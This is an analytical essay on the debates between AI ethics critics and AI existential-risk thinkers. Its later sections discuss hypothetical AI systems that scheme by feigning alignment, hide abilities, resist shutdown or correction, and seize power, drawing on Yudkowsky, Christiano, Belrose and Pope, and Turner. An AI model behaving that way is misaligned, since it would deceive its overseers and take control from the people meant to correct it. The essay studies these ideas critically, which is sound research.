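| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, now mostly defunct |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring change too fast for people to follow |
| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Humans will merge with machines and re-engineer the universe |
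| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide much better |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority |

Gebru and Torres invented the acronym to save space. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between the two in Truthdig, Torres recalls that every mention of someone like Bostrom required a long list of the movements he had belonged to. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, also in Truthdig, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements. This definition is so broad that it would include a person who reads LessWrong and gives to a malaria charity on an effective altruist's advice.

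Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists the evidence Gebru and Torres used: the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They use it to draw conclusions about where the movements came from, why companies want AGI, and whether anyone can engineer it safely. A reader could accept any one of these conclusions and reject the others.

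### The descent from eugenics

Eugenics began with Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist who hoped to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging others. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave, which arose once genetic engineering made it seem possible to change people within a single generation. They count modern transhumanism as part of it.

The link between eugenics and transhumanism is well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The link from transhumanism to the rationalists is just as clear, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers raising human intelligence by choosing among embryos. Philosophers call this "liberal eugenics", because parents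 would choose and no government would sterilise anyone. Torres thinks it would restrict people's freedom in practice, but the lack of government coercion is an important difference, because coercion was the worst feature of earlier eugenics.

Other parts of the TESCREAL lineage are less convincing. Much of effective altruism grew out of efforts to find the best charities for the world's poor. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has joked that he is apparently great friends with cosmists but has never met one. The ambition to build a general thinking machine is also older than organised transhumanism. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender 2026) describes the 1955 research proposal that introduced the term, which already included the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. *AI as Social Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma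 Shalizi, traces today's arguments to another source, Vernor Vinge's 1990s science fiction about a coming "Singularity".

Disreputable origins don't make an idea false. Galton also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, partly to study heredity, and fairness researchers use methods derived from it to detect discrimination by banks and employers. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, likewise traces Gebru and Torres's own complaints about a secular religion to Christian and political disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. Both histories may be accurate, but neither helps determine whether AI is dangerous.

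According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, racism, sexism and prejudice against disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Torres's most damaging example is a message that Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s, which contained a racial slur and said that black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised in 2023 and repudiated the message, though Torres complains that he never withdrew the claim about intelligence.

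Another example is weaker. Torres quotes a passage from 2002 in which Bostrom lists, among possible existential risks, the chance that people with less intellectual talent will have more children. The quotation stops before Bostrom adds that test scores had actually been rising, and that evolution is too slow to matter before other changes overtake it. (In the same passage he looks ahead to parents selecting genes for intelligence, which fits Torres's description better.)

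Gebru and Torres are right that people who talk constantly about intelligence should know how earlier enthusiasts used the idea. But quotations from prominent figures can't show how common an attitude is among thousands of members. That would take a survey that asked members and similar non-members the same questions. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* objects that the acronym encourages readers to attribute the worst views of anyone in the bundle to everyone in it. This objection seems right for the ordinary effective altruist who gives to malaria charities.

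### Whether ideology drives the race

Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but considers ideology "no less integral" to the race. There is good evidence that ideology mattered at the start. Jaan Tallinn, who has funded several rationalist organisations, was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google later bought. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, called MacAskill's book on longtermism a close match for his own philosophy. Gebru adds that Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists.

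These connections help explain who funded AGI research when most investors thought it fanciful. They explain much less about AI development in 2026, when companies with no known ties to the movements, including several in China, were building similar systems for ordinary commercial reasons. The race to build them would probably have continued even if every longtermist had changed their mind that year.

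The bundle also does not reliably predict what its supposed members will do. It includes Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying AI will cause deaths. Torres replies that both men want the same future of abundance, expanded minds and space settlement, and differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone first.

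That difference is enough to reverse the decision. Suppose two people agree that safe superintelligence would be worth 100 units, extinction −100, and not building it 0. One puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, so for him the expected value of building it is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90

The other puts the chance at 95 per cent and gets −90. They have the same values, yet one should fund the project and the other should try to ban it. To understand their disagreement, an outsider needs to know why their probabilities differ, and the history of transhumanism does little to explain that.

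In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the acronym is useful for naming assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share and often don't realize are controversial. Yudkowsky and Andreessen, for example, both assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares this to a medieval peasant hearing Republicans and Democrats argue, who would first notice what they agree on, such as that citizens should choose their leaders. But Brennan says that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone taking part in it. Many effective altruists have accepted the arguments about AI risk without wanting to settle the galaxy or live forever.

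Torres's deeper fear is that people who expect a paradise containing trillions of lives will sacrifice those alive now to reach it. Torres points out that Yudkowsky has defended an international ban on advanced AI that would allow military strikes on data centres, even at some risk of nuclear war. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on this policy than Andreessen is. Brennan answers that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres hasn't explained how anyone would enforce a moratorium without the threat of force.

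Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because people who expect AI to endanger everyone within thirty years will put it ahead of climate change whatever their philosophy. This is largely true when the danger is near and highly probable, but less true of someone who would spend billions on a tiny reduction in risk for the sake of 10⁵² future lives. That reasoning worries Torres, and Thorstad's recalculation challenges it.

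### Systems without a defined purpose

Gebru and Torres's engineering argument doesn't depend on anybody's history or motives. Engineers normally decide what a product is for, work out the conditions in which people will use it, and test it in those conditions. Gebru and Torres call a system "unscoped" if its makers intend it to do any task. Nobody can list all the situations in which people will use such a system, so nobody can design tests to cover them. Jaiswal also notes that the training datasets are so large that developers are less likely to document them or understand what they contain.

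A short calculation shows how much depends on knowing the purpose. If a program makes a serious error in a fraction p of cases, its chance of passing n tests without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a program has probability p of failing each independent test, its chance of passing n tests in a row falls below 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. A bank that wants to be 95 per cent confident that its loan-screening program makes a serious error less than once in 10,000 applications therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, which it can take from past applications. The developer of a general assistant can also run 30,000 tests, but she can't know what millions of users will ask, and she learns little from the tests about requests unlike the ones she tried.

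Some general-purpose products on the market are safe enough. The maker of a computer chip does not know which programs customers will run, but can specify exactly what each instruction does, which no developer can do for a language model. A new employee is a closer comparison because her abilities are also open-ended, and employers limit her access and check her early work. A company can likewise let a general AI system read invoices while a person approves every payment, and can then test how well the system does that task. Calling every general system inherently unsafe is therefore too strong. The argument is much more persuasive when the system can act on its own across the internet.

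*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that a company aiming at AGI has no agreed way to tell how close it is, because researchers dispute what both "intelligence" and "generality" mean. The paper cites a large literature on these disputes, including Gebru and Torres. But a developer can build a dangerous system without an agreed definition of AGI.

Many people who fear extinction make almost the same argument when they warn that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should build narrow, well-defined systems instead, and plenty of supporters of a ban on superintelligence would be content with that.

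### Ahmed's study of AI safety as a culture

The TESCREAL paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors think the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, contributed a more descriptive study to the same issue.

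Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how people in AI safety maintain their community and decide what counts as knowledge. They examined the community's online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that the overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

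In Gebru and Torres's account, recruitment and research reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who wants to do good and joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*. She follows the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. By then the community has influenced her friendships, her career and her idea of good evidence. People like her carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. Bankman-Fried's money sped up this growth in 2022, and the community survived losing it.

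This is a more careful version of the charge of insularity, because it concerns practices that anyone can observe. Its main limitation is that Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out other communities, including AI ethics researchers, who also have their own conferences, mentors and favourite texts. Economists and physicists train newcomers to think alike too. The study shows how AI safety reproduces itself, but not that it is more closed than other fields. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's faults, but may also have lost some of its strengths, by building their own intellectual world.

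### The charge of distraction

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied three days later. In the paper over which Gebru left Google, the four had called language models "stochastic parrots" because the models string together likely words without regard to meaning.

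In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) called it dangerous to distract people with "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They complained that the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic images and text were spreading, and a few people were gaining too much power. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering violent material.

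The two sides were closer on policy than this suggests. Gebru and her colleagues agreed with the letter that synthetic media should be marked, and the letter also asked for outside audits and legal liability for harm caused by AI. But they objected to the letter's emphasis on "powerful digital minds". In their view, such language makes people trust the systems too much and shifts blame from companies to machines.

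*Nature* made a similar complaint in a June 2023 editorial, which told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* objects that a bad enough disaster deserves attention even when it is improbable, so merely calling it hypothetical is not a reason to set it aside. This answers the editorial's dismissal of the danger well, but it doesn't answer the charge of distraction, because attention to one real danger can still crowd out attention to another.

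Critics have continued to make this charge. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) wrote that safety fears had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that September, after a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Sinha says this happens at least once a year. President Trump had just told the United Nations that he preferred the name "super intelligence", and Sinha argues that such terms mislead both lawmakers and the public.

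### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) describes their three online experiments from 2024, which had 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a prediction after seeing the data.

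The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the material differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

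If the charge is right, people who read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference between the two groups.

| Rating of AI's present harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI could cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI could cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
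| Likely within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likely within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Serious if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Serious if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Six of the seven differences are positive, so if anything the extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about present harms. The exception, a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, only just missed significance after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses. It didn't recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every harm instead of one chosen at random. That experiment's figures are precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales.

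The extinction headlines raised participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, so participants had evidently read them. But in every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that frightening stories make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. But distraction happens when people have to choose between concerns, as newspapers do when filling a front page and parliaments do when scheduling debates, whereas participants could rate every danger a ten. The researchers also asked participants to rank the risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI, which come closer to a choice, but they judge the charge by the ratings alone. The participants also read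 five headlines only once, which is very different from hearing about extinction for three years.

Nobody has run a comparable test on legislators or funders. Researchers could count hearings, bills and news stories about present harms before and after March 2023, and compare the change with the trend in countries where the pause letter got little coverage. The effect on funding is harder to measure because it depends on what donors would have done otherwise. A longtermist foundation that stopped funding AI safety would probably fund work on pandemics or malaria before work on facial recognition, so its safety grants may take little money from fairness research. But a university that hires a safety specialist instead of a fairness specialist directly leaves less for that research.

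The European Union's AI Act, completed a year after the pause letter, is one case in which lawmakers addressed both concerns. It regulates systems that screen applicants for jobs and loans, and it requires developers to summarise their training data and the makers of the most powerful general models to assess large-scale risks. The Act shows that one law can cover both, but nobody knows what it would have contained if no one had mentioned extinction.

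### "Normal technology"

Some researchers who study AI's present harms take a different view from Gebru and Torres. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think extinction probabilities are too unreliable for policy, became known for exposing AI products that don't work, and published the book *AI Snake Oil* in 2024. They set out a broader view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the view of many optimists and pessimists that it is a separate species.

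In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect organisations to be slow to change how they use AI, however quickly the systems themselves improve. Factories were similarly slow to adapt to electricity. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little, and the big improvements came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Slow change would give people time to notice AI failures and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor also explain that "normal", a word that has misled many readers, doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

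The central question is whether slow adoption also protects people from disaster. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal breaking into its computers can use a new system the day it comes out. An AI system that escaped its owners' control wouldn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore hold back the benefits of AI more reliably than its misuse. They would rightly answer that defenders can use AI too, but defenders usually work in organisations that are slow to adopt it.

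In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative and announced a research organisation to study how society should adapt. They chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and by how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. They place many AI company leaders high on the first axis and low on the second, and themselves in the "missing quadrant", high on both.

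This is consistent with the 2025 essay, which had already described electricity as both transformative and normal. Their view of what needs study has changed. They now want evidence on whether AI systems will speed up their own improvement, an idea central to the rationalists' argument since the early 2000s. They also count alignment as one of many necessary defences, and call for more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

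Other critics think that even calling AI a "normal technology" concedes too much. Watters (2026) rejected the label in *Refusing “Normal Technology”*, a talk on AI in education. Gebru and colleagues made a related complaint in 2023 about the pause letter's language on helping society adapt to AI. They argued that a company's plans aren't inevitable and that the public should be able to refuse them.

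When their 2025 essay became the most influential thing either had done, Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter after it and announced that they would write less about AI's present effects and more about its medium-term future. These two leading critics of AI's present failures shifted their attention because readers liked their argument against superintelligence.

### Hype and what AI could do by late 2026

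Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, are much less impressed by the technology. Their 2025 book *The AI Con* treats predictions of paradise and of extinction as two forms of the same sales pitch, since both make the product look impressive. Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, chosen by four scientists to attract a funder to a mixed set of projects. She says it still lumps together unrelated programs, such as those that predict protein shapes, play chess, recommend films or translate text. The label leads people to credit one technology with the achievements of all of them.

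This is a fair warning about the word "AI". The fact that one AI can predict protein shapes shouldn't reassure a bank that buys another to judge borrowers. But the warning applies less to today's language models than to the systems of 2015, because a single model can now translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, which used to require separate systems.

Critics who make the charge of hype also have to account for what the models had done by late 2026. In October OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, along with a version that a computer had checked line by line. A machine that only produced plausible text would not pass such a check. In November Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 model did 41 per cent of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as a professional,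 compared with 2.5 per cent for the best system of October 2025.

The critics still have a point about reliability. On a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59 per cent of the questions that it couldn't answer correctly, instead of admitting that it didn't know. A system that matches professionals on 41 per cent of projects still falls short of them on the other 59 per cent. Bender and Hanna may be right that the models don't understand language as people do, but the argument about extinction concerns what a system can do. A system that finds proofs without understanding them could presumably find security flaws in the same way. These abilities don't establish that AI will kill anyone, but critics can no longer dismiss the danger by saying that the technology barely works.

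More capable AI systems don't make algorithmic fairness less urgent either. The more useful a system is, the more employers and governments will rely on it, and the more people its mistakes will affect.

### Work that joins the two fields

Some failures concern both algorithmic fairness and AI alignment. Amazon abandoned a recruiting program that had learned, from ten years of mostly male applications, to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". A fairness researcher would call this discrimination, while an alignment researcher would say that the program was optimizing for a goal its makers never intended, choosing applicants who resembled past hires instead of finding good engineers. Both would want a way to check what a system has learned before anyone relies on it.

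The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has argued that present harms could become an existential risk. She distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecure software and economic disruption gradually weaken a society's institutions until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. If she is right, reducing today's harms also reduces existential risk. But the probability of her scenario is at least as hard to estimate as that of a sudden takeover, because it depends on many failures adding up. The idea could also easily be stretched until every social problem counted as existential.

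Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a simpler way to unite the fields in *What Is AI Safety?* They define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy as fully as work on rogue superintelligence. They note that many safety researchers and organisations don't describe the field this way and tend to concentrate on future catastrophes. Under their definition, funders would judge each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent, whichever community it came from. That would settle the argument about names, but a funder with one grant would still have to compare a biased hiring program, whose victims she can count, with a disaster whose probability experts disagree about.

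The two groups seldom work together. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller's 2025 study "Mind the Gap!" mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. If researchers chose partners at random, the figure would be about 50 per cent for fields of equal size, and higher if one field were much larger than the other. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed a small number of well-connected researchers, the fields separated sharply, so much of the existing contact could disappear if a few people changed jobs.

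## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and the view from alignment research

People who work on AI alignment generally accept that advanced AI could be very dangerous, but they disagree with Yudkowsky about how likely disaster is and whether anyone can prevent it. Many of them came to the subject through his writing, so an outsider learns more from their disagreements with him than from their agreement.

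Yudkowsky grew more pessimistic as AI improved. On 1 April 2022 he announced, supposedly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with this announcement. Yudkowsky and Soares published the book for general readers in September 2025. *IABIED Book Review*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, quotes the book's thesis that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques".

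### The argument in four steps

Yudkowsky and Soares begin by explaining how companies make AI systems. A language model consists of billions of numbers, which start out random. A procedure called gradient descent nudges each number in whichever direction would have improved the model's last answers, and repeats this until the model can write essays and computer code. Developers write the procedure, but nobody chooses the final numbers, and nobody can yet read a model's goals from them.

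The book next argues, by analogy with evolution, that training produces goals nobody wanted. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and an interest in sex rather than a desire for as many descendants as possible. The difference hardly mattered until people invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a model trained to be helpful to end up wanting things that merely went along with helpfulness during training and, once it has new options, to pursue them in ways its makers never imagined.

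A superintelligence with such goals would pursue them at people's expense. It would take resources people need and stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares think the best way to satisfy some strange set of preferences is very unlikely to include keeping billions of humans alive and well.

The last step of the argument is that humanity gets no second try. Tests on a system too weak to defeat humanity can't fully show how a stronger one will behave, and if the stronger one goes wrong, nobody will be left to fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

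The argument depends on all four steps. A reader who assigned each step a 90 per cent probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the conclusion a probability of 66 per cent. The near-certainty in the title requires about 99 per cent for each step. Carlsmith divided a similar argument into six premises and initially estimated the probability of its conclusion at 5 per cent.

### Christiano's list

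The most useful statement of where alignment researchers stand is Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which predates the book. Christiano helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. His essay responds to one in which Yudkowsky listed dozens of reasons to expect disaster.

Christiano begins with 19 points of agreement. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and permanently take control from humanity, possibly in a sudden coup. He doesn't expect a clear warning that everyone recognises, and the response to Covid made him less confident that governments would react sensibly to one. He thinks companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the market won't force them to solve it in time. He also agrees that good behaviour in training is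 weak evidence of good motives, because a sufficiently capable system with almost any motive would behave well to keep its influence.

His main disagreement is about the last step. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky often treats this as meaning that nobody can learn anything beforehand. Researchers can build small models that fail in similar ways, and can study deception before any system is dangerous enough to benefit from it. Engineers likewise test a space probe's parts before launch, even though they can't repair the probe afterward.

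Christiano also considers evolution a weak analogy, because people can deliberately shape training. He prefers to compare training to animal breeding. He thinks breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably produce friendly, correctable people, at least within the present limits of human behaviour, but might fail far beyond them. His analogy therefore makes the second step of the argument much less certain, though it guarantees nothing about superintelligence.

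Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what will happen before the critical moment. Yudkowsky often imagines a system that hides its abilities until it can win. Christiano replies that training strongly rewards impressive results, so developers would see slightly weaker abilities first. He expects AI to help with research, including alignment research, well before it can overpower everyone. The computer-checked proofs of late 2026 support his view, since AI systems were by then producing important original research and people were still in control. It remains uncertain whether similar systems can solve alignment, because no computer check will confirm that a model has good intentions.

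Christiano adds that Yudkowsky has a poor record on how research works. Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists would prove mistaken about the Higgs boson, and he expected real AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry. Christiano's complaint is about Yudkowsky's confidence, since two bad forecasts don't refute an argument about superintelligence. He thinks nobody knows how hard alignment is because society has put so little effort into it.

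How much time people would have to correct a failure depends partly on how quickly an AI system could learn what it needed to take over. Luuk simulates this with an agent that picks ideas to test. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of all ideas would work, its chance of picking a good one is

β + (1 − β) × r

If one idea in ten would work, a perfect agent (β = 1) always picks a good one, while an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 does so 19 per cent of the time. This makes the perfect agent only about five times as fast, and it could never be more than ten times as fast, however rare good ideas were. Making each test take a hundred times longer slowed even the perfect agent roughly a hundredfold. When some actions in the digital simulation also needed slow official approval, a near-perfect agent's advantage over the ordinary one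 fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

The limit of ten comes from giving the ordinary agent a tenth of perfect skill, so the simulation can't show how far a superintelligence would outpace human scientists. Its point about testing is stronger. A takeover that required new physical inventions would probably leave people some time to respond, but one that needed only computers and existing knowledge might not.

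### What reviewers made of the book

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander recalls that when he was advising on grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of better-connected groups, and it answered "moral clarity". He describes most people in AI safety, including himself, as uncertain and confused. MIRI is neither, and its confidence helps in a campaign but isn't evidence that it is right. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the only question worth asking about such a book is whether its central claim is correct.

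Critics complain that nobody can test that claim before it is too late, and that the book offers parables instead of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but everyone knows that the ice will melt. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a detailed story of how AI would win. It doesn't help with the second step, because we can predict that ice will melt only from long experience with ice, and we have no such experience with superintelligence.

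A reader who rejects the authors' near-certainty may still want to stop the race. But Christiano expects that an agreement not to build powerful AI would require a kind of cooperation between countries that has often failed when less was at stake. Governments that relied only on a halt would have no fallback if it failed, so they would still need research on making AI safe.

According to the book's online resources, an AI system would want something other than what its developers trained it to want because "there are many ways to perform well in training." Alignment researchers have disputed this counting argument in more detail than any other part of the book's case.

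### Whether most possible goals are bad

The simplest form of the counting argument is that only a few goals would lead an AI system to treat people well, while a vast number would lead it to behave well in training and badly afterwards, so its goal is probably a bad one. Carlsmith used a version of this argument in a 2023 report on "scheming", in which a system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. He admitted that the version he found most persuasive was "not especially principled".

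Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that AI systems can't learn anything. For example, a program learning to label the numbers from 1 to 30 as odd or even might see the correct labels only for 1 to 10. There are 2²⁰, or just over a million, ways to label the other twenty numbers. All of them fit the examples, but only one is completely right. If every labelling were equally likely, the program would almost certainly get some of the numbers wrong.

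But the labellings aren't equally likely. A program that prefers short rules will soon find "even if it divides by two". It might have a 95 per cent chance of choosing that rule, with the remaining 5 per cent spread over a million others. The program would then probably be right, even though nearly all the possible rules are wrong.

Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that researchers trained on 992 of a hundred million possible addition problems. The number of ways to fit those 992 answers is more than 430 million digits long, and almost all of them get most other sums wrong. The network learned to add anyway. Bad solutions were available in such cases. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to get every practice example right but do no better than chance on new ones. These networks often lay close to networks that did well on new examples, yet ordinary training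 avoided them.

Evan Hubinger and other alignment researchers replied that the argument should count a network's possible parameter settings, not the behaviours they produce. Simple behaviours are more likely because many different settings can produce them, and this method correctly predicts that networks can learn to add. Defenders still think that most of the goals training favours would be bad for people, since human welfare isn't an especially simple goal. They may be right, but this is only a guess, because nobody knows how to calculate how many of a large model's possible settings would produce each goal.

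Another reply is that wrong goals can be harder to detect than wrong arithmetic. A network with the wrong rule for addition gives wrong answers as soon as somebody tries new sums, but a system hiding its goals would give right answers, because being helpful would be the best way to avoid correction. The success of ordinary machine learning is therefore good evidence that training produces the intended abilities, but weaker evidence that it produces the intended motives.

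Belrose and Pope doubt that a model has a goal in this sense. They think "goal" is a label people apply to patterns in a system's behaviour, and that these patterns come from its training data. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it searched through more plans, it would be more likely to find odd ones that score well, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. That would be a serious failure, but the extra searching wouldn't make the program blackmail the hospital's managers or try to seize power.

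One reader of the essay cited a small experiment in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game, always putting the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run right and ignored the coin when they moved it. Varying the coin's position in a few per cent of the training games fixed the problem. So training can produce the wrong goal, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and a small change can correct it. But the researchers knew what to vary, and a developer who hasn't guessed how a goal might go wrong can't make the same fix.

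Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is "perhaps 0.1% or less". This is far too confident. They show that one argument for expecting scheming fails, but being 99.9% sure that it won't happen requires strong evidence that training prevents it.

### The power-seeking theorem

Even a system with a bad goal would be harmless if it had no reason to seek power. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that it would have a reason, because power is useful for almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved a mathematical version of this idea.

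For example, a program might have to either switch itself off for good or enter a room with three exits, each leading to a place where it will stay for ever. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four final states in 24 ways. The highest reward is in one of the three places beyond the room in 18 of them, and for being off in the other 6. A program that always gets the most reward it can will therefore stay on in three-quarters of the cases, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. If the room led to 99 places, it would stay on in 99 per cent of them.

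Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in that state, and V*(s) is the largest total reward the program can collect from that state on. E is the average over the reward functions the program might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random reward. The entrance to the room has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

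The theorem extends this to much more complicated environments. If the futures a program can reach from one state include a copy of all those it can reach from another, the first state is the more powerful one under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the second is. Since being off leaves no options, most reward functions favour staying on. In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) concluded from this that because most possible goals conflict with ours, an AI agent "would very probably resist correction".

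Turner soon had doubts. In the same year, Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, pointed out that real AI systems may fall far short of the maximum possible reward, and extended the result to other ways of making decisions. In May 2023 Turner added a note to his earlier post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". His main reason was that the theorem misrepresents reward by treating it as the program's goal. In training, reward strengthens whatever the model has just done, and the resulting model need not pursue reward itself.

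Turner's change of view doesn't show that AI systems won't seek power. He continued to worry that people would deliberately turn models into agents and give them large projects, which companies have since done. But his theorem is about every reward function someone could write down, and developers don't pick reward functions at random.

### Useful, sought, and sought at any cost

Thorstad (2026) gives the fullest criticism of the power-seeking argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims that the argument's defenders often conflate. The first is that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal. The second, which is stronger, is that many intelligent agents would therefore seek power. The argument for extinction needs the third and strongest claim, that they would seek it to a degree that permanently ends human control.

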